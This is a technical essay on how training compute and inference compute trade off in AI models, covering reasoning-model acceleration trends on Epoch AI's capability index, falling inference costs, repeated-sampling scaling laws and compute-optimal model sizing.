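Reasoning training probably makes long answers more valuable when a developer first applies it to an ordinary model, since GPT-4o gained little from many more tokens while o1 gained a lot. Qwen3.5-4B, by contrast, could already use long answers, and the extra training made it worse at using them. The evidence from simple prompting is mixed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), asking Llama 3.1 to reason first lowered its accuracy from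 30.0% to 27.4%, while Qwen3, which has reasoning training, gained about 5 points from its thinking mode. But on a second test set from other researchers, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 from 12.8% to 36.3%, so an ordinary model can sometimes use longer answers well, though less reliably than a reasoning model.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) suggests how training and longer answers interact. The researchers steered a base model's internal activity to produce particular reasoning behaviours, and used signals from a reasoning model to decide when to trigger each one. They concluded that reinforcement learning (RL) mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. If so, the full gain depends on pretraining to supply the abilities, RL to teach the model when to use them, and long answers to give it room to do so.

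Ord accepts that reinforcement learning made the longer chains of thought productive. His split between training and inference is best read as an estimate of how much of the gain a user would lose by not paying for longer answers. He is right that most of the early gain in mathematics depended on extra tokens. This doesn't show that inference caused most of the gain, because the older model couldn't have used those tokens nearly as well.

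### Whether the cost of long answers persists

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer outputs, but disputes that users will have to keep paying today's prices for them. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about a ninth of the tokens. Each token was more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year.

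Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The decline comes from models that need fewer tokens, more efficient software, cheaper chips, and smaller models that match older large ones. It may slow if models below a certain size can't do general agent work. Benchmarks may overstate the decline, because small models trained on a larger model's outputs tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

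*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured these costs from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. Among models that offered a new combination of score and price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 per year on GPQA Diamond and 12 on Mock AIME, so Epoch AI is right about any fixed score. Over the same period, however, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, depending on the benchmark.

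Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that holding cost constant reduces the rate of improvement in scores by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 15% on Mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. This reverses the order in Ord's results, where longer answers mattered most on Mock AIME and least on GPQA Diamond. One reason is that they hold dollars fixed instead of tokens, and a dollar buys more tokens each year. Their figures also cover many models over 19 months, so they include improvements unrelated to reasoning. The GPQA Diamond result also depends on which models are included. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set a new record when they appeared, although seven is too few for a firm conclusion.

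Inference spending can also rise because models are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model hasn't become less efficient if it uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long. It suggests measuring the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task, and counting only a rise in that fraction as inference scaling. Ord makes a similar point about agents. If both the length of the tasks they can do and the cost of doing them triple each year, agents stay equally competitive with people. The distinction matters less for AIME or GPQA Diamond, where the questions stay the same and longer answers mean more work per question.

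### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would save copies of one model throughout its reinforcement learning, starting before the first step, and test each copy at many token budgets. Since every copy would have the same pretraining, the results would show the effect of training at each length and of length at each stage of training. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and actual answer length at several budgets, since a model may not use all the tokens it is allowed. Repeating the training with different length limits would also be useful, because in their results the limit changed how well the model used long answers.

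METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes several ways to summarise such curves. An evaluator can compare scores at a fixed cost, compare the cost of reaching a fixed score, or measure how fast the score rises with cost. The first two methods can rank the models differently when the curves cross, as the two Qwen3.5-4B curves do. METR also warns that stopping a long run early isn't equivalent to a run with a small budget, because a model that is told its budget may use a different approach.

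Ord's exchange rate is a good summary if more RL shifts the whole curve towards fewer tokens, so that ten times more RL compute cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 3 at every score. But if RL also raises the highest score a model can reach, no number of extra tokens would get a model with less RL to those higher scores. Epoch AI thinks this has happened on many of METR's tasks, which earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found that newer models improved mainly in reliability and the range of tasks they could do, and less in efficiency. Successive releases also differ in pretraining and data, however, so only comparing saved copies from a single training run could show how much of the wider range comes from RL. Large developers have such copies of their leading models but rarely publish results from them.

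## Progress over time for models with and without reasoning training

Large developers rarely publish results from inside a training run, but release dates and benchmark scores are public, even for closed models such as o1, whose training compute is secret. If reasoning training raised scores as much as the earlier comparisons suggest, the best scores should have jumped, or started to climb faster, after September 2024.

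### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onward.

| Measure | What it covers | First forecasts start from | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of tasks a model can do | January 2024 | Yes |
| Combined Math Index | Competition and research mathematics | September 2024 | Yes |
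| WeirdML V2 Index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No |

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Epoch AI used the logarithm of this measure, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line. The second used two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, which allows both a jump and a change of pace. The third could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five accelerate smoothly, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

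A more flexible curve usually fits past data better even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curve and repeated the test until no models were left. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each cutoff.

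Across the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break between two kinds of model.

Fitting two lines also depends on hindsight. No reasoning models were public in June 2024, so a forecaster could not have drawn the second line or known that one would be needed. The test helps in choosing a description of past progress, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted o1 from the trend.

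WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best, meaning that models kept improving at about the same pace as before. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a modest change in pace.

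### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record for their group when they came out, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and another to the 10 record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 ECI points a year, and the line for models without reasoning training rises by 6.

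When the index was new, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the time horizon doubles about every four months at 14 points a year and about every ten months at 6 points a year.

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the line for models with reasoning training was already 4.7 points above the line for models without it. Models without reasoning training took about nine months to improve by that much. The gap had grown to 8.3 points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

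Epoch AI classified every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except seven that it named, among them o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It classified every later model as reasoning, even some that answer without a separate chain of thought. None of those set a record, so they did not affect the reasoning line. The larger drawback is that the non-reasoning line has no data after February 2025.

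Two later models scored close to that line when it is extended at the same pace. The extended line reaches 138.1 in late July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Instruct scored 139.0, and 143.1 in early May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's version for quick replies, scored 143.6. The main GPT-5.5 model had scored 158.7 two weeks earlier. The Qwen and Instant scores are only a rough guide to where the line might have gone, because two models are too few to establish a trend and neither was trained purely in the older way. Developers now use reinforcement learning and the outputs of reasoning models to improve their quick models too.

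### How much depends on GPT-4

The slower line is much less certain than the faster one. The table shows the slopes after refitting the lines to Epoch AI's published scores with some models left out.

| Record-setting models in the fit | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, all 13 | 14.2 |
| Reasoning, without o1-mini | 13.9 |
| Reasoning, without OpenAI's Pro versions | 13.2 |
| Non-reasoning, all 10 | 6.4 |
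| Non-reasoning, without GPT-4 | 10.8 |

Removing GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8, because nearly a year passed before another model in the data beat it. Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points in February 2024, and the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points over the next twelve months. It is not clear that GPT-4 should be left out, since the trend would then start at the end of a plateau. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Still, a claim that reasoning models improve more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, a single model from March 2023.

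The jump remains when GPT-4 is left out, with the reasoning line starting about 5 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. In terms of the earlier formula for scores and compute, release dates support a rise in the level of scores more firmly than a permanent change in their rate of improvement.

OpenAI's Pro versions use more inference compute per answer than the standard versions, and they set five of the 13 reasoning records. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. Replacing the Pro versions with the next-best record-setters lowers the slope by only a point. But standard reasoning models also use long chains of thought, so this comparison removes only a small part of the effect of inference compute.

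### A break before the first reasoning model

In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. It fitted two line segments to the best ECI score at each date, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

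The date is weaker evidence against the reasoning explanation than it seems, because Epoch AI required the two segments to meet. The fitted curve therefore can't jump, so if scores did jump, the steeper segment has to start before the jump to reach the higher level in time. The September 2026 update shows how large this effect can be. Its line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the line for non-reasoning models in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model used to fit it.

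The break date alone therefore does not show whether progress accelerated early or jumped later. The 11-point rise among non-reasoning models between February 2024 and February 2025 is better evidence that progress was speeding up even without reasoning training, and it is consistent with the gains in mathematics at equal compute before o1. There was probably both an early acceleration and a later jump.

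METR's data gave a later break, in October 2024, and a smaller increase in pace, about 40%. In these data, the two groups had similar time horizons at first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which Epoch AI classifies as having no reasoning training, had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview and 39 for o1. The uncertainty intervals for all three overlap widely.

### Checking the forecast

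The September 2026 line used record-setting models up to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, and Epoch AI extended it to the end of the year. The forecast for 26 November was 168.6, with a 90% interval of 165.0 to 174.7 for a new record-setting model.

Over the summer, the line was slightly above the top models' scores. In mid-August it stood at 164.5, while Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for the lead at 169 on 23 October, about 2 points above the line and well inside the interval. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026), and the two now lead that index. To fall outside the interval,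 they would have needed to beat October's leaders by more than 5 points. Scores have clearly kept rising at the reasoning pace, since the old non-reasoning line would have reached only about 147 by mid-November.

The comparison is less precise than the decimals suggest because Epoch AI recalculates all scores together whenever it adds results. When GPT-6 Astra was new, Lee reported its score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its October score was 3 points higher, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI has also replaced the statistical model behind the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

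A forecast less than six months ahead is also a weak test of why scores rose. A straight line drawn from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 without accounting for reasoning training rises 11 points a year and reaches 167.7 in late November 2026. The scores so far do not show whether that forecast or Epoch AI's is more accurate.

### Mathematics, code and other tasks

The three measures that show acceleration draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI says developers have deliberately worked on these fields, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

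WeirdML complicates this explanation. Its tasks involve writing code, and a program scores the result, yet its scores kept rising at the same rate as before. Being easy to check isn't enough if developers don't also train models on similar tasks under similar conditions, and apparently they did less of that for WeirdML. Even mathematics and programming scores don't always rise together. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the ECI restricted to mathematics and 164 on the version for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

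By contrast, Ho and Berg found little advantage for reasoning models on GeoBench and creative writing. Their comparison doesn't show whether progress on those tasks has since sped up.

Progress can also be fast outside mathematics and code if success is easy to recognise. Mantell and Stewart report that in tests on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. Models did worse when Epoch AI gave them 11 tasks from its own work. The leading models were best at coding and data analysis but fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

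Those results measure how good models are now, and 11 tasks provide little evidence about the pace of improvement. To find out whether progress on open-ended tasks has changed, someone would have to repeat the same tasks on models from 2023 to 2026, with graders who don't know which model did the work.

### What else changed with the dates

Part of the acceleration may come from how the scale is built. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that equal steps on the ECI are equal only under the assumptions of its statistical model. People also choose benchmarks with current models in mind. The same distortion could affect METR's time horizon, so agreement between the two measures would not independently confirm the acceleration. This objection applies mainly to the slopes, which compare scores in the low 120s in 2023 with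 scores in the 160s in 2026. The late-2024 gap between reasoning and other models is less affected because it covers a short stretch of the scale.

Even if the acceleration is real, we can't identify its cause from release dates. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and writing out a chain of thought all arrived within the same few months. Training data improved over the same period. A line fitted to release dates combines the effects of everything that changed, and it would look the same whichever change contributed most.

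Spending also grew. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Some of the money pays for larger pretraining runs. OpenAI credits *GPT-6 Astra* to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so the recent gains on the reasoning line probably come partly from pretraining.

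A rough calculation limits how large those gains could be. Within Meta's model families, the ECI rose by 5 to 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If pretraining compute grew fourfold a year, in line with Anthropic's spending, it would add

5 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 3 points a year at the lower rate

15 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 9 points a year at the higher rate

That range includes the non-reasoning models' 6 points a year but falls short of the reasoning models' 14. Pretraining compute would have to grow between 9-fold and 630-fold a year to produce 14 points a year by itself. Spending is only a crude guide to pretraining compute, since it also covers experiments and serving customers, and cheaper chips buy more operations per dollar. Larger pretraining runs could therefore explain a substantial part of the rise in scores since 2024, but probably not all of it.

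## Experiments and formulas that combine training and inference compute

Experiments can separate the effect of training compute from that of inference compute, which comparisons by release date cannot do. Researchers train models with different amounts of compute, then test each one with different amounts of inference compute. Plotting accuracy against both amounts gives a surface, and each contour line on it joins the combinations that give the same accuracy. The slope of the line shows how much of one kind of compute can replace a given amount of the other.

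The earlier formula for scores describes such a surface if its extra variable z is the logarithm of I, the inference compute per answer:

score = a + b × log₁₀ C + d × log₁₀ I

Here b is the number of points gained from ten times more training compute (C), and d is the number gained from ten times more inference compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^(b/d) times more inference compute to keep the same score. If b is 20 and d is 15, that is about 22 times. On logarithmic axes, the lines of equal accuracy are straight except where one kind of compute stops helping.

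### Early exchange rates

The first clear measurement came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves using AlphaZero, a method that also searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. A larger tree takes more inference compute. Jones tested networks from different stages of training on a 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

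For the same playing strength, ten times more training compute cut the search compute needed by a factor of about 15. This held until the search tree was down to a single node and no search remained to cut. Each network's strength followed an S-curve as its search tree grew, so the gains from search also ran out. Jones had expected inference compute to be much cheaper than training compute. He explains the similar rates by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

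Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) collected such trade-offs for several techniques, including some used in language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, which the table converts into multiples. Each row gives the largest change in training or inference compute that a change in the other could offset.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
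|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | About 10 times | About 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |

Their rule of thumb was that each technique can cut either training or inference compute by a factor of about 10 if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of 10. They had no figures for chains of thought, which soon became the main use of extra inference compute.

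An exchange rate also implies a cheapest way to divide a budget. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for all its users' answers. If a tenfold increase in training allows a tenfold cut in inference, the developer can provide the same quality with 10 units of each, or 20 instead of 101. More generally, if β powers of ten in training replace α powers of ten in inference, Epoch AI shows that total compute is lowest when

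training share = α / (α + β)

At the exchange rate Jones found for Hex, α is about 1.18 and β is 1, so the training share is 54%. This assumes the developer can predict how much people will use the model and the exchange rate still holds at the chosen point.

Released reasoning models give a similar rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best models in each group used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 powers of ten, although the text of the analysis gives 1.4. The ratio in inference compute is probably lower, since models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token. The groups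 also mix developers and release dates, so this comparison is much looser than the one in Hex.

In the same data, lines of equal score bend into an L shape because each model eventually stops benefiting from a larger token budget. The straight-line formula is therefore only a local approximation.

### Ways to use more compute on an answer

The exchange rate depends on what the model does with the extra compute. The main options are:

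- **A longer chain of thought.** The model reasons for longer within a single attempt.
- **Revision.** The model reads its earlier answers and writes a new one.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the same question several times independently. This produces many candidates but does not choose between them.
- **Voting.** The system returns the most common of the sampled answers.
- **Selection by a verifier.** A program or a second neural network scores the samples, and the system returns the best one.
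- **Guided search.** A verifier scores partial solutions, and the model continues only the most promising ones.

Repeated sampling is the easiest to describe mathematically. If p is the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. Those attempts use about as much compute as one answer 100 times as long, except that a very long answer needs extra compute for attention.

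Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared well-known inference strategies on eight open models and four reasoning datasets, generating more than 30 billion tokens. The best strategy varied with the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. An equal-accuracy line should therefore either specify the inference method or use the best available method at each budget.

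### When a small model can match a larger one

Snell, Lee and colleagues compared training and inference compute directly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), published a month before o1-preview. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise its answers or to judge the steps of a solution. They then compared it on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer.

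To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total compute. A model with M times as many parameters needs M times as much compute for both training and inference. The smaller model can use the savings from both on its answers, so its inference compute can grow by a factor of

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token. With M = 14, the formula gives the following budgets:

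| R | Inference compute for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times |

The compute saved by a smaller training run is divided among all the answers the model generates. Each answer therefore gets a lot of extra compute when the model is used lightly, but with heavy use it gets little beyond what is saved by running a smaller model.

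Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and intermediate problems, giving the small model more inference compute usually worked better than using the larger model. The larger model was usually better on the hardest problems or when the model would be used heavily. At the hardest level, no inference method helped much. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

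The best way to use inference compute also depended on the problem's difficulty. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, because the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty gave about the same accuracy as picking the best of many samples, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

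Some features of the test favoured the smaller model. It had special fine-tuning, while the larger model got no extra inference compute, which might have helped it too. The compute budget also left out the 2,048 attempts per problem used to estimate difficulty, which would take far too much compute in normal use. Snell and colleagues also enlarged the model without adding training data, and dividing the extra compute between parameters and data might have produced a stronger competitor.

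The later paper *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, when a verifier guided the smaller model's search. The best search strategy again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. The result applies to one combination of training and inference compute on one well-studied kind of task, and does not show that longer inference can generally make up for a 405-fold difference in model size.

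### Repeated sampling up to 10,000 attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer (also called pass@k). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

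For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants, both negative. As k grows, a × k^b approaches zero and coverage approaches 100%. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of a sample of MATH problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. A curve through those two points has b ≈ −0.54 and predicts about 95% coverage with 1,000 attempts. The fit was poor in some cases, notably for the same model on a set of formal proofs.

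Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes but were shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis of sample count. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage. Straight equal-accuracy lines would produce this pattern.

Whether the smaller or larger model did better at equal inference compute depended on the task. Llama-3-8B always had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B on two sets of mathematics problems and one of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The comparison can also depend on price. With the same software around each model, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

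High coverage can overstate ability when a checker tests only the final answer. Coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since answers to competition problems are often small numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to school mathematics problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90%, but that model was much more capable and the problems were easier.

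### A pretraining law for pass@k

Those curves describe models that already exist. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, brought in pretraining compute with the formula

−log pass@k = E₀(k) + C₀(k) × C^(−α(k))

The left side is zero when the model always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. C is pretraining compute. E₀ is the part that more compute does not remove, C₀ sets the size of the part that it does, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. E₀, C₀ and α all depend on the number of attempts, k.

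Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this to copies of the eight Pythia models saved during training, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, E₀ fell from about 2 with one attempt to nearly 0 with 100. An E₀ of 2 caps pass@1 at e⁻², or about 14%, however much compute goes into pretraining of this kind. α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. Pretraining and repeated sampling therefore reinforce each other on this scale, and no single rate for trading one against the other holds across all combinations of the two.

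To test the formula as a forecast, they predicted the results of the largest model, trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, from those of models trained with less compute. Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of that compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models with about a thirtieth. The remaining error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10% of −log pass@k. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would put the forecast at about 3.7% or 6.7%.

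On MATH, E₀ was still about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which implies a ceiling of 64%. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's difficulty. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.4% on a similar sample of MATH problems with the same number of attempts, so the ceiling must be largely due to Pythia's data and training. The backtest supports forecasts within one model family over a modest range of compute. It provides little evidence about forecasts across a change of training method, and even the largest Pythia model had less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute.

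### Modelling a chain of thought as a series of skills

Later steps in a chain of thought build on earlier ones, so repeated attempts are a poor description of it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes reasoning as a search through skills, called directed stochastic skill search. To solve a task, a model has to apply m skills in the right order. At each step, it may choose the wrong skill or fail to apply the right one, in which case it can try again.

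*Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the resulting accuracy in compact form:

accuracy = I_p(m, Ω/ω − m + 1)

Here Ω is the number of tokens in the chain, ω is the number each step takes, and p is the chance that a step succeeds. The function I_p, the regularised incomplete beta function, gives the probability of at least m successes in Ω/ω tries. Suppose a task needs five skills and each try takes 100 tokens:

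| Tokens | Accuracy if p = 0.5 | Accuracy if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 99.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |

The weaker model with 2,000 tokens is as accurate as the stronger one with 1,000, so those two cells lie on an equal-accuracy line. With 500 tokens there is no room for a mistake, and the stronger model is about ten times as accurate.

Training affects the model's predicted accuracy through p, which rises along an S-curve as pretraining loss falls. When Ellis-Mohr and colleagues combine many skills of different difficulty, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of inference compute. This would explain the straight stretches in Jones' data and in OpenAI's charts for o1.

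The explanation generously assumes that a failed step never undoes earlier progress, that the model never stops early with a wrong answer, and that every skill has the same chance of success. Under these assumptions, any model with p above zero will solve any task if it writes for long enough. Real reasoning models plateau, so the formula is more useful for understanding the rising part of the curve than for predicting where it levels off.

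### Training a model for repeated sampling

A developer that knows how a model will be used can take this into account before pretraining. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It says that a training budget gives the lowest loss with about 20 training tokens per parameter, but it ignores the cost of using the model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated sampling to the formula behind that rule:

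L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average of −log pass@k over the problems, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of samples. E is the loss that remains however large N, D and k become, and the other letters are fitted constants. The developer chooses N, D and k to minimize L while keeping 6ND within the training budget and 2Nk within the inference budget. Halving N therefore allows twice as many training tokens and samples.

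A second version of their formula predicts pass@k directly. It estimates both the average of p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and how widely p varies between problems. Putting only the average into 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates pass@k when problems differ in difficulty. If every problem has p = 0.5, ten attempts solve 99.9% of them. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is also 50%, but ten attempts still solve only half.

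Both versions favoured much smaller models and far more training data than the Chinchilla rule does. Roberts and colleagues checked this by training 21 such models and comparing the best of them with the best conventional ones, at equal training and inference budgets. The smaller models did better on all eight tasks. On a test of simple arithmetic reasoning, a 37-million-parameter model scored 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for a 901-million-parameter model. Within the same budgets, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and sampled about 27 times, while the large one was trained on about 5 tokens per parameter and sampled once.

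The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, though the recommended amount of extra training data was somewhat lower. After one type of fine-tuning, the small model led 66.8% to 57.6% on a set of science questions. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that straying far from the best ratio of data to parameters wastes pretraining compute, but they gave each model the same number of samples. A small model can make up for that waste if it gets more samples for the same money.

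All the models in the experiment had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues extend the recommendation to 10²⁵ FLOP, an extrapolation by a factor of about 400,000. Their method also counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, which helps a user only if something can identify that sample. Because the two budgets are separate, the method doesn't show how to divide money between training and inference. None of these formulas includes RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines RL compute with pretraining in experiments on chess.

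### How answer length and use change the best model size

The division between training and inference depends on how many answers the model will write and how long they are. Take a model with 20 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens:

training: 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

one 10,000-token answer: 2 × 20 billion × 10,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

After 3 billion answers, inference has taken as much compute as training. The number of parameters cancels out, so the general rule is

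break-even number of answers = 3 × training tokens / tokens per answer

With 500-token answers, the same model would break even only after 60 billion answers. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a rate of 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 3 billion long answers would take 300 days.

Past the break-even point, it becomes especially worthwhile to make the model smaller and train it for longer. A rough calculation shows by how much. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite fits in which loss falls with approximately the cube root of both parameters and training tokens. Together with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this means that two models have the same loss if they have the same value of

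1/N^(1/3) + 1/(D/20)^(1/3)

Based on this, the next table shows which models match the 20-billion-parameter model's loss with the least total compute for training and generating answers.

| Answers | Tokens per answer | Best size (parameters) | Training tokens | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 billion | 500 | 48 billion | 1.9 trillion | 6.9 × 10²³ |
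| 3 billion | 10,000 | 23 billion | 6.9 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 billion | 10,000 | 15 billion | 28 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Only the total number of generated tokens matters here, so ten times as many answers have the same effect as answers ten times as long. With 3 billion long answers, the 66-billion-parameter model would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, almost twice what the best choice would need. The original 20-billion-parameter model's total is within about 3% of the minimum, so a developer doesn't need to predict demand very precisely.

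The calculation assumes that models with equal loss need equally long answers, which may not be true. The 23-billion-parameter model would lose its advantage if it needed more than about 2.6 times as many tokens as the 66-billion-parameter model to reach the same accuracy. The cube-root fits may also fail for models trained on very large amounts of data per parameter.

### Where more inference cannot replace training

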